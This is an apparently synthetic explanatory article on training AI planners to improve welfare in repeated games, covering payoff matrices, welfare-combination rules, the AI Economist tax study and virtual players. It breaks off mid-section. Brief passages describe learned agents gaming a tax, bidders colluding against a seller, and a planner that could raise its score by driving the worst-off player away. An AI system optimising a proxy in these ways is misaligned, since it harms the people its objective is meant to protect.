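# Training AI to Improve Group Outcomes in Repeated Games: Welfare, Engagement and Manipulation

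## Repeated social dilemmas and policies that intervene in them

In economics, a social planner sets the terms on which other people deal with one another, for example by fixing a tax or dividing a budget. Economists have mostly used equations to work out what a good planner would do. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to act as the planner. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review this approach, called deep mechanism design, in a paper of the same name. The network intervenes in many simulated games, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of intervention that raised a chosen score.

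Someone therefore has to decide what the score should be. It could be the money that group members take home, how often they cooperate, whether they would vote for the policy, or how much they use the service that runs it. These quantities can rise and fall together, but they don't always. When they don't, the choice of score determines what happens to the group, so one quantity can't reliably stand in for another.

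### The dilemma between two players

The simplest setting in which the question arises has only two people in it. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, built an experiment on networks of people out of the following game. Each of two linked players chooses to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating costs a player 0.05 and gives the other player 0.10. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. A player's own payoff, the amount he or she takes away from the round, is then:

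| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| **Player defects** | 0.10 | 0 |

A player does 0.05 better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, a defector earns 0.10 rather than 0.05, and against another defector, earns nothing rather than losing 0.05. If both players defect for this reason, they earn nothing, although they would have earned 0.05 each by cooperating. A game like this is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by not contributing even though all would be better off if all contributed.

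Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The concept is used to predict what self-interested players will do, and the predicted outcome need not be good. In a dilemma it isn't, because each act of cooperation adds 0.05 to the pair's total earnings and neither player cooperates in equilibrium.

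The usual social dilemma with more than two players is the public goods game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), each of N players decides how much to put into a shared fund, the experimenter multiplies the fund by a factor M, and everyone receives an equal share of the result. Each contributed unit therefore returns M/N to each player, which creates a dilemma when M/N is less than 1 but M is more than 1.

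*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) used groups of four, gave each player 20 units and multiplied contributions by 1.6, so each contributed unit returned 0.4 units to every player. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 units instead of 20. If one player keeps his 20 units while the other three contribute everything, he ends with 44 and they each end with 24. Taking a share of what others contribute without contributing is called free riding.

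### What repetition changes

In a repeated game the same players face the same rules round after round, so that earlier choices can affect later ones. A player can then answer a defection. Suppose that after each round of the pair game another round follows with probability δ, and that both players use this strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. Two such players expect to earn 0.05/(1 − δ) each over the whole game. A player who defects at the start gets 0.10 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

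0.05/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.10, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

So if the chance of another round is at least 50%, reciprocity makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium too, even though both players still care only about their own money. Reputation extends reciprocity to larger groups, because a third person who saw the defection can also refuse to cooperate with the defector. This requires players to recognise one another. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) list knowing who is who and being able to talk among the conditions that sustain reciprocation in the laboratory.

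Repetition does not remove the bad equilibrium, though. Cooperating with someone who never cooperates loses 0.05 a round, so permanent mutual defection is stable for any δ. Many other patterns, such as cooperating every other round, are also stable if the game is likely enough to continue. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that when a dilemma has several equilibria and some leave everyone better off than others, a planner may be able to move the group towards a better one without anyone having to become less selfish.

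The argument fails if players know which round is last. Self-interested players defect in the last round because no rounds follow it. Their choices in the round before therefore can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Experimenters guard against this by concealing the length of the game. McKee and colleagues ran 15 rounds without telling participants how many to expect. Koster and colleagues ran 40, also without announcing the number, and based the bonus on a randomly chosen number of rounds so that participants would gain little by guessing when the game would end.

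### Why contributions fall

People in these experiments contribute more than the argument from the last round predicts. *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, a study of how default options affect cooperation, reports that contributions typically start at 40–60% of what players have and then decline quickly. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite an earlier comparison of 237 games, in which contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round.

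There are two main explanations for why contributions fall over time. One is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do and stop when free riders disappoint them. The other is that many people start out confused and gradually learn that contributing costs them money. Ordinary experiments can't separate the two, because players see both what others gave and their own earnings.

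Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated these in an experiment with 616 participants in Lausanne, mostly students, who played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. When participants saw only their own earnings, contributions fell from 49% to 18%. When they saw only one another's contributions, contributions fell from 47% to 29%. Showing earnings as well as contributions also sped up the decline, although anyone who understood the rules could have calculated the earnings. In a side test where the other three "players" were computers choosing at random, 82% of participants still contributed something, even though this helped nobody.

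This is good evidence that confusion matters, but weaker evidence that disappointment doesn't. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw others' choices than in groups that saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups had no information, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) also found that a significant fraction of reciprocators became unconditional defectors during the experiment, while the reverse rarely happened, so the disposition to reciprocate may itself weaken.

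The cause of the decline matters when designing an intervention. If players are learning that contributing is unprofitable, contributions will probably keep falling until it becomes profitable. If reciprocators are contributing less because others free ride, changing whom they are matched with may be enough.

### What a planner is

A planner is a learned policy that intervenes in the group without being one of its players. At round *t* it observes a state *s*ₜ, which holds whatever the designer lets it see of the group. It chooses an intervention *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), where π is the policy. The players respond, their responses produce the next state, and the planner receives a reward *r*ₜ. Its objective is the expected sum of these rewards over a game of *T* rounds:

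J(π) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T]

Because the planner's objective sums its reward *r*ₜ over all rounds, the planner can accept a poor round now for better ones later. Players still pursue their own payoffs, and the planner's reward doesn't have to depend on those payoffs unless the designer defines it that way.

For McKee and colleagues' network planner, the state is the links between players and each player's last choice. The planner intervenes by recommending links to make or break, and players may refuse these recommendations before choosing again whether to cooperate. For Koster and colleagues' planner, the state is the amount left in a common pool and the history of the game. This planner intervenes by dividing money from the pool among four players, who decide how much to return, and its reward is the amount they keep.

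Planners differ in what they can change. Some move money after people have acted. The planner in *The AI Economist* (2021) sets income taxes for simulated workers, and Tacchetti and colleagues describe another that could pay or fine simulated players in a two-person dilemma. That planner first learned to reward cooperation, then switched to fining defection once cooperation had spread and the rewards had become expensive. Other planners decide how much each person gets to begin with, as with the common pool. Both kinds produce a mechanism, which is a rule that sets what each player receives based on what the players have done. People can also write such rules by hand.

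Policies can also change the links between players, the information they see or the messages they receive, without changing the payoff rules. Information alone can do harm. In *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, Zhu (2026) reanalysed an experiment with 1,462 participants in which letting players see their neighbours' wealth lowered cooperation, even in groups where everyone had started with the same amount. McKee and colleagues suggest that a language model could send messages explaining a planner's policy to the group in ordinary words.

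### How the planner learns

Reinforcement learning is the method that finds the policy. The network begins by intervening at random in simulated games. After each stretch of play, training makes an intervention more probable if more reward followed it than the network had predicted, and less probable if less did. In the actor-critic family of methods, to which McKee and colleagues' algorithm belongs, the basic step moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

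(*G*ₜ − *V*(*s*ₜ)) ∇_θ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *G*ₜ is the reward collected from round *t* onwards and *V*(*s*ₜ) is the prediction. Nobody has to supply equations for how the group will react. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, contrasts this with dynamic programming, the older technique, which needs a full model of the environment and the reward in advance.

These methods need a very large amount of experience to learn from. McKee and colleagues allowed up to 50 million simulated rounds per training run, far more than people could play, so virtual players (models fitted to human play) replace people during training. Rawat also warns that these methods are sensitive to their settings and can settle on an inferior policy without any outward sign. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies from different random starting points and got similar policies, which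 is some reassurance in their case.

A further difficulty is that a learner may treat the other players as part of its environment only while their behavior stays fixed (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). This condition holds for virtual players with frozen parameters, but not for a population that slowly adapts to the planner after its release.

### Changing only the reward

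Suppose the two players of the pair game now defect every round. The planner has one available intervention, a monitoring scheme that costs each player 0.06 per round and fines a player 0.10 for defecting. With the scheme on, both players cooperate because the fine is larger than the 0.05 that defecting saves. Each earns 0.05 from the game and pays 0.06 for the scheme.

A planner trained to maximise the share of cooperative choices learns to keep the scheme on. Both players then always cooperate, but the pair loses 0.02 every round. A planner trained to maximise the pair's total payoff learns to leave the scheme off. Neither player then cooperates, and the pair earns nothing, which is still better than a loss. The two rewards conflict only when the scheme costs the pair more than they gain by cooperating. At a cost of 0.02 per player, both rewards would favour the scheme, and the pair would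 earn 0.06 a round.

Among real people, punishment can raise contributions to a public good while lowering earnings. Alsobay and colleagues ran public goods games with 7,100 participants under 360 conditions, half of which let players pay to punish one another. In the first wave of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully. In a second wave, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the drop was just short of conventional statistical significance.

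The effect of punishment on earnings varied widely around the average. In one setting of the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81. A planner that could only permit or forbid punishment would tend to permit it if rewarded for contributions, but if rewarded for earnings, it would have to learn in which settings punishment raises them.

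Simulations also show that results depend on the objective chosen. *The AI Economist* compares its learned taxes with existing schedules under two objectives, one utilitarian and one that multiplies equality by productivity. The Saez tax, a formula from tax theory, always did better than the US federal schedule on the utilitarian objective but often did worse on equality times productivity. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), a planner controls the precision of the information given to agents who also learn from one another. Planners with an altruistic objective always raised the agents' welfare, while planners with a biased one lowered it by 40 to 50%. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but percentages from simulated agents are weak evidence of its size in people.

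A designer who chooses group welfare as the objective must still choose a rule for combining individual outcomes into one number. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best policy can depend heavily on that rule.

Four objectives matter most for planners of this kind:

- Total payoff is the sum of what all players keep over all rounds, and it is what Koster and colleagues' common-pool planner maximises.
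- The cooperation rate is the share of choices in which players cooperate; McKee and colleagues give it as their main result, although their training reward combined the players' capital with the quality of the recommendations.
- Votes record which of several policies people prefer after living under them, and Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a planner to win as many as possible.
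- Engagement is observed use of a service, such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits, which a company can log without asking its users anything.

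## How group welfare is measured

A designer who builds a planner to maximise total payoff has chosen to measure each player's welfare by the money that player keeps, and the group's welfare by the sum of these amounts. The designer could change either choice without the other, for example by adding up reported happiness instead of money, or by still measuring money but considering only the player who has least.

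### What counts as one person's welfare

Experimenters mostly use money payoffs because they control the money and can record it exactly. The record leaves out whatever a person gave up to earn it. In *The AI Economist*, the study of simulated taxation that Zheng and colleagues published in its final form in 2022, each agent therefore has a utility that counts both money and work:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

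Here C is the agent's money, L is the labour it has done so far, and η is a positive number that controls how quickly extra money loses value. With η = 0.5, for example, u = 2(√C − 1) − L. An agent with 100 units of money and 5 of labour has a utility of 13. If it doubles its labour and ends up with 121 units of money, its utility falls to 10, although a planner that counted only money would record a gain of 21. Extra money also adds more utility for poorer agents, so going from 4 units to 9 adds as much as going from 100 to 121.

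Another view is that people are well off when they get what they prefer. Researchers infer preferences from choices or ask for them directly, for instance by letting people vote between two policies. This measure covers leisure, fairness and anything else a person cares about, but a choice is poor evidence of a preference if the person has misunderstood the options. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's side test, most people contributed money when playing with computers, more likely because they were confused about the game than because they liked giving money to computers. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people's reported preferences may not match those their behaviour reveals.

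Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to have something. It measures very different goods in one unit, so economists have used related measures to estimate what social media is worth to its users. But it rises with wealth. Suppose there is one painkiller left. Someone with 1,000 units of money would pay 50 for it to relieve a mild headache, and someone with 20 units would pay 15 to relieve severe pain. A planner that maximised willingness to pay would give the painkiller to the person with the headache.

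Researchers can also ask people how satisfied they are, say on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers can reflect loneliness or resentment, which payoffs don't measure, but they can also reflect what people are used to. Suppose two players each receive 10 units a round while everyone else receives 30. The one who has lived with this for a year might answer 7, while the one who arrived last week from a fairer group might answer 3. A planner that went by these answers would help the newcomer first, although both are treated equally badly. It could also raise its score by lowering people's expectations.

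Money is a reasonable measure of welfare in a short laboratory game with small stakes, since the game changes little else in a participant's life. It is a much worse measure for a service that people use every day.

### Combining several people's welfare

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the welfare of the *n* members of a group. Three of the common rules for combining them are short:

- The sum, also called utilitarian welfare, is x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
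- Maximin ranks outcomes by their minimum, min(x₁, …, xₙ), so that only the worst-off person counts.
- Nash welfare is the product, x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It adds up the gaps between all pairs of people and scales the result by the group's size and total:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The double sum counts each pair twice. G is 0 when everyone has the same, but when one person has everything it reaches only (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 in a group of four. *The AI Economist* corrects for this so that its measure of equality covers the whole range from 0 to 1:

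equality = 1 − G × n/(n − 1)

The study measures group welfare by multiplying equality by productivity, which is the sum of what everyone has. It includes productivity because a group in which everyone has 1 unit is as equal as a group in which everyone has 100.

Suppose that a planner can bring about one of three outcomes for a group of four:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final payoffs | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 150, 20, 10, 10 | 60, 60, 50, 18 |
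| Sum | 160 | 190 | 188 |
| Minimum | 40 | 10 | 18 |
| Product | 2,560,000 | 300,000 | 3,240,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.566 | 0.181 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.246 | 0.759 |
| Productivity × equality | 160 | 46.7 | 142.7 |

For B, the gaps between the six pairs are 130, 140, 140, 10, 10 and 0, which total 430. Counting each pair twice gives 860, and dividing by 2 × 4 × 190 = 1,520 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.566. Equality is then 1 − 0.566 × 4/3 = 0.246, and 0.246 × 190 is about 46.7. For C, the gaps are 0, 10, 42, 10, 42 and 32, which total 136. The Gini coefficient is 272/1,504 = 0.181, equality is 1 − 0.181 × 4/3 = 0.759, and 0.759 × 188 is about 142.7.

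So B is best by the sum, C is best by the product, and A is best both by maximin and by productivity times equality.

The sum ranks B above C by 2 units, even though B's three poorest members have 40 units between them and C's have 128. Maximin avoids this, but it would rank A above an outcome in which three people had 1,000 each and the fourth had 39. The product responds to proportional changes, so doubling one person's payoff makes up for halving another's. From A to C, two people gain 50%, one gains 25% and one loses 55%, so the product rises by about 27% (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 0.45 ≈ 1.27).

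Productivity times equality looks like an even compromise between two goals, but it has an odd property. When both factors use the same payoffs, the formula simplifies to the sum minus the total of the pairwise gaps divided by n − 1. In a group of four, with payoffs in order from lowest to highest, that is the same as

2 × lowest + 4/3 × second + 2/3 × third + 0 × highest.

The richest person's payoff has no weight in the score. If the 150 in B were 1,500, the score would still be 46.7. A planner with this objective has reason to care what the richest person earns only if some of it reaches the others.

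Rules that weight people by rank belong to a wider family, the generalised Gini welfare functions. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these functions as having positive weights that fall strictly from the poorest person to the richest. Nearly equal weights approximate the sum, and putting nearly all the weight on the poorest person approximates maximin. Productivity times equality falls just outside this definition because it gives the richest person zero weight.

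### Whether welfare can be compared between people

Adding two people's payoffs assumes that a unit of payoff is worth as much to one as to the other. The economist Lionel Robbins objected in the 1930s that no observation could establish this. If one person says that a unit means twice as much to him as to his neighbour, no instrument can show whether he is right.

The ranking of the three outcomes depends on how much a unit is worth to each player. Suppose each unit is worth twice as much to the fourth player as to the others. The sums become 200 for A, 200 for B and 206 for C, so C comes first. If a unit is worth three times as much to the fourth player, the sums are 240, 210 and 224, and A comes first. Any of the three outcomes can therefore have the highest sum, depending on the relative worth of a unit to the fourth player, which nobody has measured.

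Economists often avoid such comparisons. They count a change as a clear improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses, which they call a Pareto improvement. This works when a dilemma has one equilibrium that is better for everybody, but it can't rank A, B and C, because every move from one to another leaves at least one player worse off. Individual rankings give a little more guidance. Three of the four players earn more in C than in A, and three earn more in C than in B, so C would win a majority vote if people voted for their own payoffs. But the vote would count the fourth player's loss of 22 units the same as a loss of one unit. Tacchetti and colleagues also point to impossibility results showing that strategic voting is inevitable in voting systems based on rankings, unless the system has some other undesirable property, such as a dictator or a cycle in which each option loses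 to another.

Nash welfare avoids part of the problem. Doubling the fourth player's payoffs doubles the product for every outcome, so C stays first whatever a unit is worth to that player. But the product depends on where zero is set. Suppose each player would have had 10 units without the game, and only gains above 10 count. The product is then 30⁴ = 810,000 for A and 50 × 50 × 40 × 8 = 800,000 for C, so A ranks above C. The designer therefore has to defend a baseline instead of a unit, which may be easier because what people would have had otherwise is at least partly a matter of fact.

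One can also deny that comparisons between people are arbitrary. Severe pain is worse for one person than a mild headache is for another, and behaviour and circumstances are evidence of this even though nobody can feel both. This evidence is too rough to show that a total of 190 is better than one of 188, but it may well be enough to reject B if living on 10 units means going hungry.

This reply seems right for large differences. A planner can't avoid comparing players' welfare by using money, since adding up money treats a unit as equally valuable to everyone. A designer can vary this assumption and check whether the ranking changes. B's lead disappears once a unit is worth 25% more to the fourth player than to the others.

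### A welfare formula that set a tax

In *The AI Economist*, a designer writes down a welfare formula and a planner tries to maximise it. The simulated economy is a two-dimensional world in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. More skilled agents earn more from the same work. Each game lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of every year, the planner can change the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner can observe trade but not skill, so it can't tax skill directly.

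Zheng and colleagues tried two definitions of welfare. The first is productivity times equality. The second, which they call utilitarian, averages the agents' utilities with weights inversely proportional to pre-tax income instead of adding them up. An agent who earns 10 therefore counts nine times as much as one who earns 90. The planner's reward at each step is the change in welfare since the previous step.

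Both the agents and the planner learn by reinforcement learning. This makes training unstable, because a change in taxes changes which actions benefit the agents most, and the agents' response changes which taxes are best. Zheng and colleagues began with easy problems, such as an economy without taxes, and gradually moved to full taxation. They also rewarded some randomness in behaviour so that neither the agents nor the planner settled on a strategy too early. Training both together meant the planner could learn how agents respond to taxes that no government has tried, which historical data can't show.

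In a one-step economy, the planner rediscovered the tax prescribed by the Saez formula, which is a useful check because that tax is theoretically optimal there. In one four-agent version of the larger world, the planner's taxes beat the Saez tax by 8% on the utilitarian measure and by 12% on productivity times equality, although the agents had learned to game the tax by shifting income between years.

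The first version of *The AI Economist*, from 2020, shows how much the welfare formula matters. Compared with no taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product of the two rose by roughly 30% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). Every tax in the comparison lowered productivity, so a planner choosing among these policies by productivity alone would have chosen no tax. *Tax Relief the AI Way*, a newsletter summary of the work, gives the equality-times-productivity scores as 1,664 for the learned tax, 1,435 for the Saez tax, 1,278 for no tax and 1,261 for the US federal schedule. The federal schedule was therefore slightly worse than no tax by this formula.

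Tacchetti and colleagues note that few governments would consider the learned tax rates, which were above 50% at every income level and reached 80% for lower incomes. High rates on low incomes needn't hurt low earners here, because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Suppose there are two agents, and the tax is 80% on the first 20 units of income and 50% on anything above. An agent with an income of 10 pays 8, and an agent with an income of 90 pays 51. Each gets 29.5 back, so the poorer agent ends the year with 31.5.

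A more serious doubt is whether people would behave like the simulated agents. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* describes these agents as far more rational than any human. People who played the game often reached lower utility than the agents, even though their screens gave them extra help in understanding the economy. Brookings also considers an economy of wood, stone and houses too simple to produce realistic behaviour. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that everyone involved in the project thought realistic scenarios would need more than the four workers in the first version. The 2022 paper simulated up to ten workers.

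Zheng and colleagues write that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. Their results are good evidence that a learned planner can outperform a standard tax formula on a stated measure of welfare, in a simulation where the researchers know the agents' utilities exactly because they wrote them. With real taxpayers, people would disagree even about the value of η.

### Four measures side by side

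A designer who is only studying a group, not training a planner, can measure its welfare with more than one number. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argue that no single number can adequately track a group whose members' interests partly conflict, so they use four.

Their simulated players collect apples from a shared field. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that players have stripped bare never recovers within that game. Players can also hit one another with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps. For N players and T steps, with Rⁱ as the total reward of player *i*, the measures are as follows:

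- Efficiency is the group's expected reward per step, (R¹ + … + Rᴺ)/T.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the players' total rewards.
- Sustainability is the average time at which players collect their rewards. If they collect evenly over 1,000 steps it is about 500, and if they strip the field halfway through it is about 250.
- Peace is the average number of players who are in the game rather than in time-out.

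This version of equality has no n/(n − 1) correction, so with twelve players it can't fall below 1/12. Its values aren't directly comparable with those in *The AI Economist*.

Perolat and colleagues trained each player only on its own reward and tracked the four measures as the players learned. The players began by moving at random, and over about the first 900 games they learned to head for areas with more apples and to stop using the beam, which brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful during this period. The players then became so good at collecting apples that they stripped the field and collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games, both efficiency and sustainability began to recover, and they eventually rose slightly above their original levels.

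Peace fell steadily during the recovery because the players had learned to knock one another out of the game. With fewer players collecting at any moment, the apples could grow back. Anyone who looked only at efficiency would conclude that the players had learned restraint. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable. Inequality also rose on maps where players could keep others out of an area. A planner with efficiency as its objective would have no reason to prefer restraint to exclusion.

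### Choices that repeated games add

Payoffs in a repeated game arrive over time, so a designer has to decide how many rounds to count. Suppose a common pool yields 10 units a round if the group looks after it, or 60 units at once and nothing afterwards if the group empties it. Emptying the pool is better over five rounds, when looking after it would yield only 50 units, but much worse over 40 rounds, when looking after it would yield 400. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an earlier version of Koster and colleagues' common-pool study, describes a game with an unknown number of rounds in which any money left in the pool at the end is lost. A planner that knew which round was last would therefore do best to hand out everything just before the end, and its score would not measure what happened to people who needed the pool later.

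Discounting is a gentler way of limiting the horizon. The designer multiplies a payoff in round *t* by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the game has no fixed end, 10 units a round is worth 10/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100 units when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.8. A planner who could instead empty the pool for 60 units would preserve it when γ is 0.9 and empty it when γ is 0.8. γ can represent either the chance that the game continues, which is a feature of the game, or a moral judgement that later payoffs matter less. That judgement is contestable if different people receive the later payoffs. Designers also sometimes lower γ because training is easier over short horizons, and this can introduce a judgement about welfare that nobody intended.

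The rule for combining payoffs can apply to each round or to the final totals. If two players take turns receiving 10 units while the other gets nothing, every round is as unequal as possible, but their totals are equal after an even number of rounds. Final totals are usually the fairer basis if players can wait for their turn, which they can't do if each round's payoff is that day's food.

Players may also leave. Suppose the fourth player in outcome C quits with 18 units and the designer measures only the remaining three, who have 60, 60 and 50. The minimum rises from 18 to 50 and the average from 47 to about 57. Productivity times equality rises from 142.7 to 160, the same score as A, without anyone gaining anything. A planner could learn to produce this result by making the game unpleasant for whoever is doing worst. The simplest protection is to fix the list of members at the start and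 keep counting those who leave. The designer must then estimate how they fare elsewhere, since leaving may have been good for them.

People outside the group can be easier to overlook. Tacchetti and colleagues describe simulations of repeated auctions among the same bidders, in which learning bidders came to collude, more often when the winner paid their own bid than when the winner paid the second-highest bid. If the group consists of the bidders, keeping bids low is successful cooperation and raises everyone's payoff, but the seller earns less. Whether a planner should encourage that kind of cooperation depends on whose welfare is counted, and choosing a formula for combining the bidders' payoffs doesn't settle that.

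### When earlier payoffs change the best action

A planner that maximises the sum of payoffs can ignore the past, except where it affects what can still happen, because one more unit adds one to the total whoever gets it. Under most other welfare rules, the value of another unit depends on who gets it, so the planner must also consider the past.

Siddique and colleagues give an example with two recipients and a welfare rule that puts more weight on whoever has less. The planner has one decision left and can give one unit to either recipient. Suppose the weights are 2 for the poorer recipient and 1 for the richer. If the first recipient already has 10 and the second has 2, giving the unit to the first produces a welfare of 2 × 2 + 11 = 15, while giving it to the second produces 2 × 3 + 10 = 16, so the second should get it. If the amounts are reversed, the first should get it. Nothing else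 differs between the two cases, so a planner without a record of what each recipient has already received can't make the right choice in both.

This is a problem for reinforcement learning because its standard methods assume a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything that matters for the next decision. The solution is to put the missing information into the state. Let **R**ₜ be the list of what each recipient has received before round *t*, **r**ₜ what each receives in that round, and φ the welfare rule. The planner now observes (*s*ₜ, **R**ₜ) instead of *s*ₜ alone, and its reward is the increase in welfare:

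reward at round *t* = φ(**R**ₜ + **r**ₜ) − φ(**R**ₜ)

Over the whole game, these increases add up to the welfare of the final totals minus the welfare at the start, because the intermediate terms cancel. An ordinary learning algorithm can then maximise a welfare rule that doesn't break down into separate rounds. Siddique and colleagues call this setup a welfare-augmented Markov decision process. If the designer discounts payoffs, the state must also include the current discount factor. The planner in *The AI Economist* also receives the change in welfare at each step as its reward.

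Repetition makes this difficulty more common. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (Ai, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies one-off decisions, such as whom to admit to a training programme. In a one-off decision, a designer who thinks money has diminishing value can convert each person's outcome into utility and average as usual. Only rules such as the Gini coefficient, in which one person's contribution depends on how others fare, need special treatment. In a repeated game, diminishing value is enough to cause the difficulty, because the value of another unit to someone depends on how much they have already received.

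When outcomes depend on chance, the larger state doesn't settle whether a welfare rule should apply to expected payoffs or to final totals. Suppose a planner tosses a coin and gives 10 units to one of two people and nothing to the other. Each can expect 5 units, so a maximin rule applied to expected payoffs gives a score of 5. But one person always ends up with nothing, so the expected value of the minimum is 0. Siddique and colleagues say that fairness requires the welfare of expected payoffs, yet their equivalence theorem concerns the expected welfare of final totals. These two measures can differ whenever outcomes are uncertain and the rule isn't a plain weighted sum. For people who will play only once, the welfare of final totals seems the better choice, since the loser of the toss receives nothing despite having an expected payoff of 5.

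Experiments by Siddique and colleagues show that giving a policy information about past payoffs doesn't guarantee that it will help the worst-off. They took policies trained to maximise a plain sum of rewards and, without changing them, added a second network that shifts the choice of actions towards those it predicts will increase welfare. In a simulated conservation problem with two species, this produced the highest minimum populations of all the methods they compared. In a harvesting problem with four crops in place of people, it raised the total reward of one standard algorithm, PPO, from 700 to 804, but raised the reward from the worst-off crop only from 0.01 to 0.03. Training PPO on the welfare rule from the start raised the reward from the worst-off crop to 52 but cut the total to 483. Two other algorithms trained on the same rule still left the worst-off crop near zero.

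## Training an intervention policy on simulated players

Once a designer has chosen a welfare rule, the planner still has to find interventions that raise welfare, and doing this by trial and error with real people would be very expensive. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to divide a group's shared fund. They spent about $40,000 on 1,656 participants, who played 1,242 games of ten rounds each, so a game cost roughly $32. The last stage of training alone used 10,000 updates, each calculated from 1,000 simulated games. At that rate, playing those ten million games with people would have cost over $300 million.

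An untrained planner also intervenes more or less at random, and the first groups to play under it would bear the consequences. *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* notes that costs, time constraints and ethical questions grow as a public goods game becomes larger and more realistic, and that human experiments have rarely gone beyond groups of a few dozen. Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that training a planner directly on people is rarely feasible. Researchers therefore train it on virtual players and involve people only at the beginning and end of the process.

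### From human games to a trained planner

The game in *HCMD-zero* comes from Koster and colleagues' earlier voting study. One of four players receives 10 coins every round, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund, which is multiplied by 1.6, and a planner decides what share each player gets back. Participants play one game under each of two planners and then vote for the one they want to play under again.

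Training starts with human games. Koster and colleagues used pilot games that people had played under several mechanisms and with various starting amounts. This variety is useful because games played only under equal shares contain no direct evidence of how people react to unequal shares.

Next, the researchers fit the virtual players. In *HCMD-zero*, a neural network takes in the players' endowments and contributions so far, and outputs a probability for each possible contribution from 0 to 10 coins. Training adjusts the network to minimise

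−Σ log p(the contribution that the person actually made),

where the sum runs over all the recorded choices. A choice to which the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. The network therefore learns to spread its probabilities as people spread their choices, without any assumption about what people want.

A second model predicts votes by giving each game a score. The score is a weighted sum of 120 numbers, which are the endowment, contribution and payout of each of the four players in each of the ten rounds. The weights are fitted to data, and the game with the higher score is more likely to get the vote. The researchers held back 30% of the data to choose each model's size, since a model that is too large fits its training games closely but predicts new ones poorly.

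The planner then plays against these virtual players, whose parameters stay fixed, and reinforcement learning or a similar method improves its policy. This training took a few hours on one graphics processor. Finally, the researchers test the planner on new people and compare it with other mechanisms. McKee and colleagues' network planner, for example, raised cooperation in real groups after training in simulation. Researchers can also use the new human games from the test to refit the virtual players and train the planner again.

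### Three kinds of virtual player

A designer can build virtual players by training a network to imitate people, by writing a short formula for how people change their behaviour, or by letting simulated agents learn to maximise their own payoffs.

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, used a formula called the Fermi rule. In each round, player *i* compares payoffs with a random neighbour *j* and copies the neighbour's choice with probability

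1 / (1 + exp((rᵢ − rⱼ)/κ)),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two payoffs and κ sets how random the copying is. With κ = 1, a player copies a neighbour who earned 2 units more with a probability of 0.88, and one who earned 2 units less with a probability of 0.12. Oin and colleagues chose κ themselves, but a designer with human data could fit it to how often people switched. A formula with one or two parameters needs little data and is easy to inspect. It also leaves a lot out. Players who only copy can never start cooperating again once everyone around them has stopped.

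The three kinds make different predictions when the mechanism changes. Suppose all the human games so far used equal shares among four players, so each contributed coin returned 0.4 coins to its contributor. The planner now returns to each player 1.6 times what that player put in. Contributing a coin used to lose the player 0.6 coins and now gains 0.6.

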